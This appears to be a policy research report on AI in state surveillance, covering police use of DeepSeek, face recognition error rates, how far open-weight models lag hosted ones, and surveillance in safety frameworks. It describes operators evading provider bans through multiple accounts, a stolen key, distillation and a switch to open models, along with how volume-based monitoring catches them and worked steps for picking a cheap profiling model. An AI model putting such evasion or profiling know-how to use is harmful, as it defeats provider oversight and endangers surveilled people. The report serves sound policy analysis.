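Many Chinese police forces announced in 2025 that they were using DeepSeek, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The party's AI* (2025). Police in Weiyuan County said their platform could use video and other sensors to analyze suspects' movements and the features of vehicles. In February 2025, Hangzhou added DeepSeek-R1 to its "City Brain", which combines data from across the city. R1 had come out only the month before, so there was little time to test it. The institute warns that agencies and vendors have reasons to exaggerate, and that some of the capabilities they describe may be only marketing.

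*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes more modest use. It says that most police applications were still pilots and that officers mainly used DeepSeek for drafting documents and other basic tasks. This is plausible, but the source cited is a 2024 book, published before the police announcements. The book may support the paper's point that local policing still depends on manpower, but it can't be evidence of what officers did with DeepSeek in 2025.

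These accounts also leave the size of the models unclear, because "DeepSeek" could mean a small model or a very large one, as in the "cyber special operations" reports. Cheung and Lau, apparently following Chinese military researchers, describe DeepSeek-V3 as more compact than R1, but the full versions are the same size. Different police forces may also use different models. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Mei, 2026) describes a fragmented security bureaucracy that uses AI to work around its divisions, and Ohlberg found that agencies buy monitoring services from many competing vendors.

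A local system does not have to use an open-weight model. Baidu sells a content-moderation platform that customers can install entirely on their own servers, so state clients can keep their data in-house. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute reports that the platform is based on Baidu's Ernie models, but does not say how large the installed versions are.

Chinese censors use cheap labour to make up for imperfect models. Automated systems make the first pass, and people handle satire, coded speech and other difficult cases. In a sample of 100 job advertisements for content reviewers, the most common salary was between $420 and $840 a month, or roughly $2.40 to $4.80 an hour. At those wages, the 6,250 readers in the earlier calculation for the ministry would cost $120,000 to $240,000 a day instead of $500,000. The reviewers also report the software's mistakes, which gives developers new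 training examples.

The institute found that even large Chinese commercial models, including DeepSeek, performed poorly in minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, so filters based on them miss many posts. Companies still advertise for reviewers who can read these languages. A state-funded laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing is developing models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, partly to monitor public opinion. In September 2025, China Mobile's Tibet branch issued a notice seeking a contractor to move a Tibetan language model to servers with Huawei chips. The notice is good evidence that the model exists, but not that the police use it.

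### Faces and number plates

Much automated surveillance needs no general language model. Chinese police had face-recognition cameras, phone trackers and biometric databases well before the DeepSeek announcements. After the "White Paper" protests against Covid lockdowns in 2022, the authorities tracked down even protesters who had covered their faces, and warned them at their homes not to protest again. In 2020, a police ministry newspaper reported that a system in Hangzhou had recognized a fugitive on the street and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes.

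A face-recognition model converts a picture of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for stored photographs. If two lists are close enough, the system reports a match. A larger watch list therefore means more chances of a false match. Suppose the system wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, and the watch list has 10,000 faces. The chance that it stops a given innocent passer-by is:

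1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.01

A station with 50,000 passengers a day would have about 500 false alarms. The similarity score that officers see is not the probability that they have the right person. In the Moscow case, the system reported an 85 to 90 percent match for the boy whom the police beat, according to the Human Rights Foundation.

American immigration officers use a face-recognition app called Mobile Fortify. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* describes a raid in which the app misidentified the same woman twice, although ICE calls its results a "definitive" determination of someone's immigration status. One case can't establish an error rate, but it shows that the app is in use and that its results are not definitive.

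Surveillance systems often link an identified face to other records. The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights*, summarizing a New York Times investigation, describes an unsecured police dashboard apparently built for officials in the Chinese city of Zhangjiakou. It held nearly 12,000 entries on foreigners and others, and combined face recognition with passport details, phone numbers, finances and relationships. Linking such records is ordinary database work. Some of the journalists listed had never been to the city, and how the police used the dashboard is unknown.

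Number-plate cameras work in a similar way. Software reads the characters on a plate, and a database search finds other places where cameras have recorded the car. The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026) notes that local police departments in the United States use cameras from the company Flock for this. Slashdot's *Flock is Secretly Building a Powerful New Prompt-Based AI Tool for Police* (2026), which summarizes a Wired article, reports that Flock has built a tool that can identify drivers and track vehicles in response to prompts. The tool lets an officer search without learning how to query the database, but it still depends on the cameras and the stored plates.

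### Why leaks and inventories rarely settle the question of size

Leaks tend to reveal more than threat reports about a system's effects, but less about which model it uses. OpenAI could read the name "llama3.1:8b" in the Qianyue tool's code, but couldn't tell whether anyone had deployed the tool. +972's sources could describe the consequences of Unit 8200's models for people in the West Bank, but the article doesn't name the models. An intelligence officer may know that a system works but not how many parameters it has, or may consider that detail too sensitive to share.

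Procurement records mostly show what an agency wanted to buy. Cheung and Lau found dozens of Chinese military notices for DeepSeek-based tools over six months, on a platform that publishes around 25,000 notices of all kinds a day. A contract is evidence of a purchase, but neither a notice nor a contract shows that the software worked. Buyers may also name DeepSeek partly for political reasons, since Chinese officials present it as a national achievement.

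The most secretive agencies are the hardest to study through procurement records. Ohlberg notes that Chinese military and intelligence units usually don't publish detailed ones, while hospitals, courts and local governments do. A count of public contracts would therefore make hospitals appear to monitor public opinion more than intelligence agencies do. Private contractors can also be hard to follow. In The Intercept's discussion, reporter Sam Biddle says that capabilities once associated with agencies like the NSA are now for sale, and that even "a contractor in Virginia" can have them.

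Official inventories are easy to misread too. Mobile Fortify has two entries in the Homeland Security inventory because one agency operates it and another has access, so a count of entries would include it twice. A program that disappears from the inventory may continue under another name. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Palantir Awarded $30 Million to Build ImmigrationOS Surveillance Platform for ICE* cites a finding by the American Immigration Council that the department marked some AI programs as inactive in 2025 while moving their functions into large platforms from companies such as Palantir. Leaks can fill some of these gaps, but they may include tools that are hardly used. Cushing (2026) describes a leaked list of surveillance tools available across ICE, including phone location data and face recognition, but the list doesn't show how often officers use them.

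Hardware records could narrow down a model's size even when its name is missing. For example, a police station that runs "DeepSeek" on one ordinary workstation is almost certainly not using the full R1. A record of an eight-chip server purchase would be less informative, because the same machine could run one large model or many copies of a small one.

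## What restrictions on frontier models change, and for how long

Once an agency runs a model on its own hardware, no AI company can stop the agency from using it. Restricting access to the most capable models therefore has almost no effect on simple surveillance work such as labelling messages, which anyone can already do with a downloaded model. It has more effect on building surveillance systems and running difficult investigations. Losing access to a hosted model may delay an operator by months, and monitoring by AI companies has exposed operations that might otherwise have stayed secret.

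### The argument for irrelevance

The argument has five premises:

1. Surveillance analysis can run on models that no provider controls.
2. Operators whom a provider refuses or bans will move to those models.
3. The most capable models add little that surveillance needs.
4. Safeguards on hosted models let most requests through anyway.
5. Restrictions have no other useful effects, such as exposing operations or discouraging governments.

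If all five premises were true, restrictions would be pointless. Local analysis is clearly possible, since Mali's intelligence service runs its Lakana 360 platform locally. The evidence for the other premises is mixed.

### Where blocked operators go

Displacement is an operator's move to another model after a refusal or ban. The best evidence for it comes from Anthropic's Jacob Klein, who told Sabin that operators moved to open-source models after the company's safeguards or bans created too much friction. This suggests that they preferred Claude as long as it was easy to use. Klein did not say how many moved or how well their new models worked.

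Blocked operators have options besides open-weight models. In a case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, an Iranian developer of spying tools spread the work across free accounts in 16 single-member organizations. In another, criminals used a stolen key to a victim's AI account for about three weeks. Operators can also use several companies' models. OpenAI told Anthropic about banned users who had returned to OpenAI's platform, and the tip led Anthropic to a Kenyan propaganda operation that was using Claude.

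| Replacement | Who can still watch or refuse | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| New account with the same provider | The same provider | Little, until the next ban |
| Another company's hosted model | The new provider | Little, if the models are similar |
| Open-weight model on a rented server | Possibly the server's owner | Some quality and setup time |
| Open-weight model on the operator's own hardware | Nobody outside | Some quality, setup time and the price of the hardware |

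Companies can make it harder for banned users to switch to another hosted model by sharing what they know about them, as OpenAI did in the Kenyan case. This doesn't stop someone who has downloaded a model, and that model may refuse very little. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI. The test did not cover surveillance, but a model that helps with those tasks seems unlikely to refuse to summarize a phone call.

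### Why the strongest models are missing from the cases

The operators described in Anthropic's report built a national interception platform and mapped opposition networks without using the company's Fable or Mythos-class models. This supports the premise that surveillance doesn't need the strongest models.

But the operators had little opportunity to use them. Anthropic disrupted the surveillance operations between January and July 2026. It announced Claude Mythos Preview that spring but gave it only to trusted defenders of computer systems, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Claude Fable 5 was not publicly available until early June, judging by the dates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The cases show what operators could do with weaker models, but not how much more they could have done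 with stronger ones.

The cases are also stronger evidence against restricted release than against monitoring. Keeping Mythos Preview from most customers did not prevent any of these operations, because Haiku, Sonnet and Opus were good enough. However, those models are also hosted, and Anthropic found the operations by monitoring their use. A policy that covered only the strongest model would have missed every surveillance case in the report.

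Restricted release may not contain a model's abilities either. The only misuse of a Fable or Mythos-class model in the report was illicit distillation, which means training another model on a stronger model's answers without permission. Distillation can pass some of a restricted model's abilities to a model with no restrictions.

### How much refusals stop

Operators can get a good deal of help even without switching models. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, tested the free public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026 with 55 plainly worded requests about surveillance and related abuses. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of them (60 percent).

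ChatGPT helped with six of seven requests about physical infrastructure such as camera networks, but with only two of seven about automated surveillance with little human review. It helped with all four requests that combined several kinds of surveillance. In one response, it refused to help suppress dissidents and then described in general terms how a government could identify protest organizers. Counting refusals alone would therefore overstate how much help the safeguards prevent.

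Hussain developed the requests partly by trial and error and chose them to cover a wide range of scenarios, so the 60 percent figure does not estimate how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. One person judged the answers, although two AI models agreed with that person on 85 to 96 percent of them. Some requests also had ordinary uses, such as arranging cameras in a shopping centre. Each request asked for only a single paragraph or a piece of code, which is far short of a working system, and nobody tested whether the advice would help someone build one.

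Hussain tested refusals but did not test OpenAI's monitoring of its users. Each request went into a new session without a login, so OpenAI had no account history that would reveal a pattern. An operator who spends months building a platform through one account leaves far more evidence.

Hussain thinks a skilled surveillance engineer would probably manage without ChatGPT, but that a less skilled person or a state with limited technical capacity could gain a meaningful advantage from it. This fits the case of the consultant who built Lakana with Claude. If so, the strength of a model's safeguards matters most when these less capable users turn to it.

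Claude's safeguards were also uneven. Claude refused some of the most serious requests in the operation against Uyghurs in Syria, but in one of the cases involving Chinese police and state security, it complied across many sessions and Anthropic's safeguards did not intervene. The premise that safeguards let most requests through is plausible for design advice but does not hold for every kind of request. The requests that do get through are a reason to improve safeguards as well as to doubt them.

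### Catching an operation by its volume

A monitor that misses almost every request can still catch an operation that sends thousands. This is the basis of Boaz Barak's argument in the Windows on Theory essay that imperfect safeguards can still prevent mass surveillance. Suppose a monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of noticing each request from a surveillance operation. The chance that it notices at least one of 5,000 requests is:

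1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 0.99

For an operator who sends only 100 requests, the chance is about 10 percent. Barak's argument is therefore stronger for reading a whole population's messages than for profiling ten petitioners. Much of the surveillance in the threat reports targeted small groups.

The calculation also assumes that the monitor has a separate chance of detecting each request. If every request looks like ordinary office work, the monitor might miss all 5,000. False alarms are also a problem, as they are for the ministry that reads everyone's messages. A provider that handled a billion requests a day and wrongly flagged one in a million would have 1,000 false leads to investigate daily.

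The effect of exposure depends on when it comes. Anthropic banned the S2T account while the company's platform was still a pilot, but it could not prevent the deployment of Lakana. Still, people outside Mali's intelligence service now know what Lakana can do, which might have stayed secret if the consultant had not used Claude. Journalists, foreign governments, and people in Mali who need to protect themselves can use that information.

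Strict refusals can make monitoring less useful by driving operators away. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, 100 operators want help. If a company refuses few requests, 60 of them might use its model, and it might catch a quarter of those, or 15. If it refuses almost anything suspicious, only 20 might use the model, and the company would catch 10 if it caught half of them. The stricter company would help fewer operators but also catch fewer. Klein's remark about friction suggests that this trade-off is real.

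### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows what can happen when one company refuses a government that has other suppliers. In summer 2025, the US Department of Defense expanded a contract with Anthropic to as much as $200 million. The contract ruled out using Claude for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to a speaker in a Hoover Institution discussion.

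The department, by then renamed the Department of War, later demanded that its suppliers permit "all lawful use". Anthropic would not drop its two limits. In late February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". According to *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, no American company had received that designation before.

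Without the contract, Anthropic would have lost one customer, but the designation threatened its business with others. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel explains that if the designation survived, companies such as Amazon, Google and Nvidia would have to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work. The power to make such designations comes from a 2018 defence bill and was meant to keep parts from the Chinese company Huawei out of military hardware. The Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law intended to keep factories running during the Korean War. Patel thinks the government could reasonably have bought from someone else, because an army should not depend on a supplier that might cut it off, but he thinks it had no right to try to destroy the company.

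A few hours after the designation, Hegseth and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement in principle for OpenAI's models to replace Claude. In May, the Pentagon made deals with eight other companies.

The phrase "all lawful use" covers more than it may seem to. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous paper, explains that US agencies can buy data about Americans from companies and analyze it in bulk, with certain phone location records as the main enforceable exception. An AI model could use such data to give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. *All Lawful Use* found nothing in the published parts of OpenAI's agreement that would prevent this. Barak says the agreement does rule out such analysis.

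The published excerpts don't settle the disagreement. The anonymous authors say OpenAI's limits could work only if it is allowed to build technical safeguards that block some lawful uses. They add that OpenAI has revealed too little about those safeguards for outsiders to judge them. Barak says OpenAI will not, for now, work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, and that the contract doesn't cover domestic agencies such as ICE or the FBI. Some of the agencies most likely to conduct surveillance are therefore outside the agreement, whatever uses its wording allows.

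The Pentagon had a replacement, at least on paper, within a few hours of Anthropic's refusal. The replacement was also a hosted model, which OpenAI planned to run only in the cloud, where it could apply its own safeguards. If the Pentagon had downloaded an open-weight model, no supplier could have enforced any limit. Its choice of another hosted model suggests it cared about quality or support, which gives the companies that host models some bargaining power as a group.

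That power weakens with every additional supplier. If each of eight companies had an 80 percent chance of insisting on a particular limit, and they decided independently, the chance that all eight would insist is:

0.8⁸ = 0.17

The government needs only one company to comply. The dispute is also not evidence that Anthropic's refusal prevented any surveillance. According to Patel, the Pentagon says mass surveillance is already illegal and Anthropic's limits are unnecessary. Patel doubts this assurance because the NSA used a secret interpretation of the law to collect Americans' phone records before Snowden revealed it.

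### Whether a refusal can set a norm

Patel praises Anthropic's refusal despite expecting the technology to spread. Patel predicts that by late 2027 or 2028, open models will be able to do any mass surveillance that the best hosted models of early 2027 can do. A government could then ignore the companies' limits, and the main remaining obstacle would be the political expectation that it doesn't spy on everyone. Patel thinks a company that refuses now helps establish that expectation.

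The predicted date seems too late for some tasks. Patel's own estimate for watching every American camera used the price of open models already available in March 2026.

Some evidence suggests that the refusal influenced OpenAI. It took over the contract within hours, but it also told the public that its models would not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. OpenAI might have promised this anyway, but the dispute made it harder to stay silent. The government's response, however, showed other companies that refusing can hurt them.

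A norm works only if someone can punish a government for breaking it. American courts, journalists and voters have some power to do that. Mali's intelligence service removed a legal check from its own system, so a contract dispute in Washington is unlikely to restrain it.

### How far open models are behind

How long restrictions can withhold an ability depends partly on how soon an open-weight model gains it. Raschka measures how far an open model lags by counting back to the first day a public hosted model scored at least as high on an index of general ability. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level 64 days before Moonshot AI released Kimi's weights on November 4, 2026. Counted from December 3, the lag was 93 days.

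The lag grew from 64 to 93 days only because time passed while Kimi was still the best open model. The 64-day figure better describes how long a restriction lasts, because that level of ability was available only through a hosted model for those 64 days. The lag at release was between 71 and 130 days for three earlier open models, Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3.

The lag depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates for several skills, including reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. For cybersecurity, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives one estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry gives another in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026.

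| Ability | Open models measured | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 at release, 3 by December 2026 | Raschka |
| General, American models only | Amazon Ergo | 6 | Raschka |
| General | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 | Barry |
| Furniture assembly | Several | About 7 | Epoch AI |

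None of these tests measures surveillance. A long investigation may be more like hacking than like answering separate questions, because hacking also involves many steps that depend on earlier results. Six months may therefore be a better guess for investigations than three. An agency that won't use Chinese models would also have had to wait about six months for Amazon Ergo to reach Claude Fable 5's level.

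The lag between the best hosted models and open-weight ones has been fairly short for some time. Epoch AI put it at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. In cybersecurity, AISI found that it had shrunk from the six to ten months seen through most of 2025. These estimates mostly start from the day the public could use a hosted model, so a company can lengthen the lag by keeping its best model private for longer.

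### What a few months are good for

In cybersecurity, defenders can use a delay to repair software. Fasano and colleagues report that the restricted release of Mythos Preview helped trusted defenders find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks by itself, came out within five months, but attackers who used it could not exploit any flaws that defenders had already fixed.

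There is no equivalent repair for surveillance. A person can move to an encrypted app or delete old posts, and a legislature can ban bulk purchases of personal data, but few legislatures act within five months, and millions of people won't change how they communicate because a new model is announced. The same delay therefore probably helps less against surveillance than against hacking.

The delay may happen once or repeat, depending on the task. Sorting messages by topic has a fairly fixed difficulty, so once an open model can do it well enough, restricting frontier models no longer keeps agencies from doing it. Finding people who are trying to hide can get harder as those people learn to avoid detection, so an agency that is always six months behind the frontier may remain at a disadvantage.

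### How far small models are behind

The best open models are much too large for a laptop. Even at 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 44 times the 32 GB of memory on an RTX 5090, NVIDIA's top gaming card. The three-month lag therefore applies to an agency that owns or rents a large server.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best hosted ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag may be somewhat longer in real use, because developers tune small models to particular tests more often than large ones.

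Its data show how much the choice of test matters. The table applies Raschka's method to two models, comparing each with the first hosted model in Epoch AI's data that scored at least as high. The July 2025 version of Qwen3 30B has about 31 billion parameters, slightly too many to count as a small model. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B has 22 billion.

| Test | Qwen3 30B, months behind | gpt-oss-20B, months behind |
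|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index of several tests | 6 | 8 |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 8 | 11 |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 8 | 15 |
| LMArena, people's votes on answers | 8 | 15 |

A six-month lag is the most favourable result for these models. The small model was 15 months behind when people chose between answers, which may be closer to how an officer would judge a summary. A model that is good at science questions may still be bad at identifying the right person among several named Marta.

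Newer evidence is less direct. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracked the best open model that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro from 2024 to 2026. The laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB, so the improvement came mainly from better models. This helps anyone who wants to run a model privately, but a laptop with 128 GB can hold models well above the 30-billion-parameter limit.

In a talk reported by AI Engineer, Ahmad Osman predicted that one RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, about 18 months after the talk. AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the hosted frontier on cybersecurity. Together, these figures imply a delay of about two years between a hosted model and a similarly capable one on a gaming card. Osman called his forecast conservative, but it covers only one model. A reasonable estimate for consumer hardware is six months to two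 years, with longer delays more likely for difficult work.

### Simple analysis

Restrictions on new models no longer delay the use of AI to label messages, extract names or summarize short texts. Llama 3.1 8B has been available since July 2024, and nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. Newer small models are better, and a few hundred labelled examples can improve them further. An operator who uses a hosted model for convenience still risks exposure, but a ban would probably delay the work only until the operator had set up a local model.

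### Building surveillance systems

Restrictions can still interrupt the building of a surveillance system, but open models have made restrictions less effective during 2026. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than every hosted model available to the public before early June 2026, including most of the Claude models that the operators in Anthropic's report could have used. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes particularly large improvements in Kimi's ability to write, debug and revise code.

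A consultant who lost access to Claude today could therefore switch to an open model about as capable as the one that helped build Lakana. Other companies rent out such models, so the consultant wouldn't need to own a server. The switch might take days or weeks, though it could take much longer for someone who relied on Claude's programming tools or understood little of the code. Bans can also disrupt maintenance, since surveillance software needs updating whenever a phone network or website changes. One of the Iranian units in Anthropic's report used Claude to maintain existing code as well as to write new tools.

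If every hosted provider enforced a restriction, it would have more effect than one company's ban, because only open models would remain. The restriction would still have to cover ordinary programming requests, which are hard to distinguish from requests for surveillance software.

### Harder investigations

Restrictions probably matter most for profiling, matching anonymous accounts and following up unexpected leads. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Gemini found about six times as many correct facts as the open model Qwen3 Coder. An agency with a large server might wait three to seven months for an open model as good as today's best hosted ones. A town police force with one gaming graphics card might wait six months to two years, or use more officers to check a weaker model's work.

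How much a delay protects people depends on whether the information will still be useful later. If the ministry needs six months to work out where Marta's group is meeting on Thursday, the meeting will be over. But if it has saved posts from an anonymous account, it can try again with every new model until one identifies the writer.

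## How the whole ecosystem could be assessed

Before an AI company releases a new model, it mostly tests whether the model can do something dangerous that earlier models could not. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards because this ability was new. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise begins its assessment of misuse with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

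A test like this reveals little about sorting intercepted messages. Astra could presumably do that well, but so can models that people downloaded years ago, so a good score would give OpenAI no reason to treat Astra differently. The companies also give small models little attention in their rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that the company shrinks from a larger one ordinarily needs no extra safety measures if the larger one was below the "High" threshold. This makes sense for building a biological weapon, where the first capable model matters most, but for surveillance it may matter more how many copies of old models are in use.

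### Surveillance in the safety frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangers they test for and what they do about them. OpenAI has two, and it wrote the second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. The other two leading American companies have one each, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). None of the four frameworks has a category for surveillance.

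| Framework | Main risks | How serious the harm must be |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
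| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Catastrophe, such as the destabilization of global systems |
| Google | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misaligned models | Severe harm, or significant harm at some lower thresholds |

Surveillance would probably not qualify for OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Mass surveillance is plausible, and parts of it are measurable. But OpenAI measures severity by deaths, injuries and financial losses, and a population too frightened to protest may suffer none of these. The harm also tends to build up over years. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the criteria, and wrote that many of the problems persuasion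 raises need society-wide solutions. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the criteria may have changed.

Anthropic leaves risks that are not catastrophic to its Usage Policy and its research on AI's effects on society. In practice, it treats surveillance as a customer breaking the rules and looks for it after release. OpenAI makes a good argument for this approach in its second framework, where it writes that monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than testing beforehand, because much of the danger lies in how people use the model. The same is true of surveillance, but monitoring can't detect a model that runs on a ministry's own computer.

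Governments have commissioned a broader review of AI risks, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues. A summary by IISD, a research institute, lists its systemic risks as effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. The summary doesn't list surveillance separately, but people are less autonomous when they know that the police read their messages.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

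*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the harm a model adds to what people could already do without it. An assessor first describes a threat, then asks how common it already is and how well existing defences work. The assessor then estimates what the model adds and how hard that addition would be to defend against. This avoids blaming a model for something anyone could do with a search engine.

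The result depends on what "already" means. Suppose an agency's analysts can write 10,000 dossiers a month with a new frontier model. This figure and the others in this table are invented.

| What the agency would use otherwise | Dossiers a month | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 500 | 9,500 |
| Analysts with software from 2021 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| A small open model | 8,000 | 2,000 |
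| A rival company's equally good model | 10,000 | 0 |

All four answers are correct. Someone who warns that AI is transforming surveillance is thinking of the first row, while someone who calls restrictions on frontier models pointless is thinking of one of the last two, so they may argue even if they agree on every fact.

OpenAI suggests 2021 as the baseline for deciding whether a danger is new. By that standard, labelling messages is hardly new, since researchers could already fine-tune RoBERTa to do it in 2019, but turning two years of someone's messages into a readable dossier is, even if a free model can now do it.

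A baseline that moves with every release can also hide a large change. If each of ten new models lets the agency write 10 percent more dossiers than the last, the total increase is:

1.1¹⁰ = 2.6 times

No single release looks important, but the agency ends up with more than two and a half times as many dossiers. A similar problem arises when two companies offer models that are equally good at the task. Withdrawing either one changes nothing, so each has a marginal risk of zero, even though together they account for the whole increase.

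The frameworks deal with this differently. Google reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. Two companies could each make this argument about the other's models. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if it announces the change, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic says it will acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from everyone else's. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major part in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its board and an independent trust must approve the risk report. An assessment of surveillance could follow Anthropic by reporting both total and marginal risk, starting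 with the total.

### A worked assessment

An ecosystem assessment would start with a task and then identify the models that can do it. Suppose a police force wants to guess facts such as people's jobs and home towns from short posts. The tests in *Stop Tracking Me!*, which used replies that each hinted at one fact, provide enough data for a rough example.

1. Set the acceptable error and cost. The force only wants leads for an officer to check, so it accepts guesses that are right half the time. It wants to use a laptop it already owns.
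2. Test open models, starting with the smallest. Llama 3.2 1B was right 33 percent of the time and Llama 3.2 3B 54 percent, so the search ends with the 3B model.
3. Record the hardware and the release date. At 4 bits per parameter, the model's weights take up about 1.5 GB, which fits on almost any laptop. Meta released it in September 2024.
4. Measure what a better model adds. GPT-4o was right 71 percent of the time, which means 170 more correct guesses for every 1,000 people.
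5. Repeat the test with new models.

A second force wants to put the guesses straight into people's files and requires 60 percent accuracy.

| | Leads to check | Entries in a file |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy required | 50% | 60% |
| Smallest open model that reached it | Llama 3.2 3B | None of the small models |
| Memory for weights | 1.5 GB | – |
| Available since | September 2024 | – |
| Extra correct guesses per 1,000 with GPT-4o | 170 | 130, compared with the best small model |

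Raising the required accuracy by 10 points changes the answer from "any laptop since 2024" to "no small model yet", so an assessor should publish results for several levels of accuracy.

These results are too uncertain to rely on. With 525 replies, each score has a margin of error of about four points, so the 3B model only just passes, and the best small model scored 58 percent but its true score might be above 60. A proper assessment would need several thousand texts, including posts that contain no clues, to count how often a model makes up an answer. Newer small models probably do better than the ones tested, and GPT-4o is no longer a frontier model, so the gap in December 2026 could be larger or smaller than 13 points.

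Retesting every three to six months would be reasonable, because open models trail hosted ones by a similar amount of time. Anthropic publishes its risk reports at the same interval. Retests should include old models as well as new ones, because better tools can improve an unchanged model's results, as they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the profiling experiment. For the same reason, OpenAI treats any single test as a lower limit on what a model can do.

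The UK's AI Security Institute already compares open and hosted models on hacking, and could add surveillance tasks. But a public report that names the cheapest model for profiling people would also help secret police choose one. The institute could publish only the model's size and release date and share the details with trusted governments, though some of them might want to use the model for surveillance themselves.

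### Data, staff and the rest of the system

The police force's model would get the same score whether the force had ten public posts about each person or everyone's tax records. In the United States, agencies increasingly share such records. Nazzaro reports in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) receives taxpayer data from the Internal Revenue Service, Medicaid data from the health department and passenger information from airport security. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists told Nazzaro that the limit on surveillance used to be collecting data and is now analyzing it. If that is right, cheap analysis makes each additional dataset more dangerous.

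The US military also buys data in enormous quantities. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, from July 2026, describes press reports that Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. If a model read every record at 100 tokens each, the daily cost at $0.10 per million tokens would be:

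100 billion × 100 × $0.10 / 1 million = $1 million

The Pentagon could afford that, but it would have little reason to spend the money, since ordinary software could discard most of the traffic first. Access to the database matters far more than which model processes the rest.

The added risk also depends on how well an agency has already connected its databases. Older platforms such as Palantir's Gotham link records that share a name or a phone number. A language model can also link texts by their content and style, as the experiments on anonymous accounts showed. This helps little if an agency has a national identity number in every file, but much more if its records are messy, so the same model could add more risk in a country with less organized records.

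Staff limit how much an agency can do with the output. During the Vietnam War, according to Just Security, a US Army programme used 1,500 agents to infiltrate and monitor protest groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, or about 67 per agent. A model could keep many more files up to date, but it can't infiltrate a meeting. Staff also determine what effect the model's mistakes have. Just Security points out that an analyst may fear blame for ignoring a correct warning more than for acting on a false one. If two offices used equally precise models, the one whose analysts were afraid to dismiss warnings would cause more wrongful police visits, and no benchmark measures that difference.

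### Evidence from operators of open models

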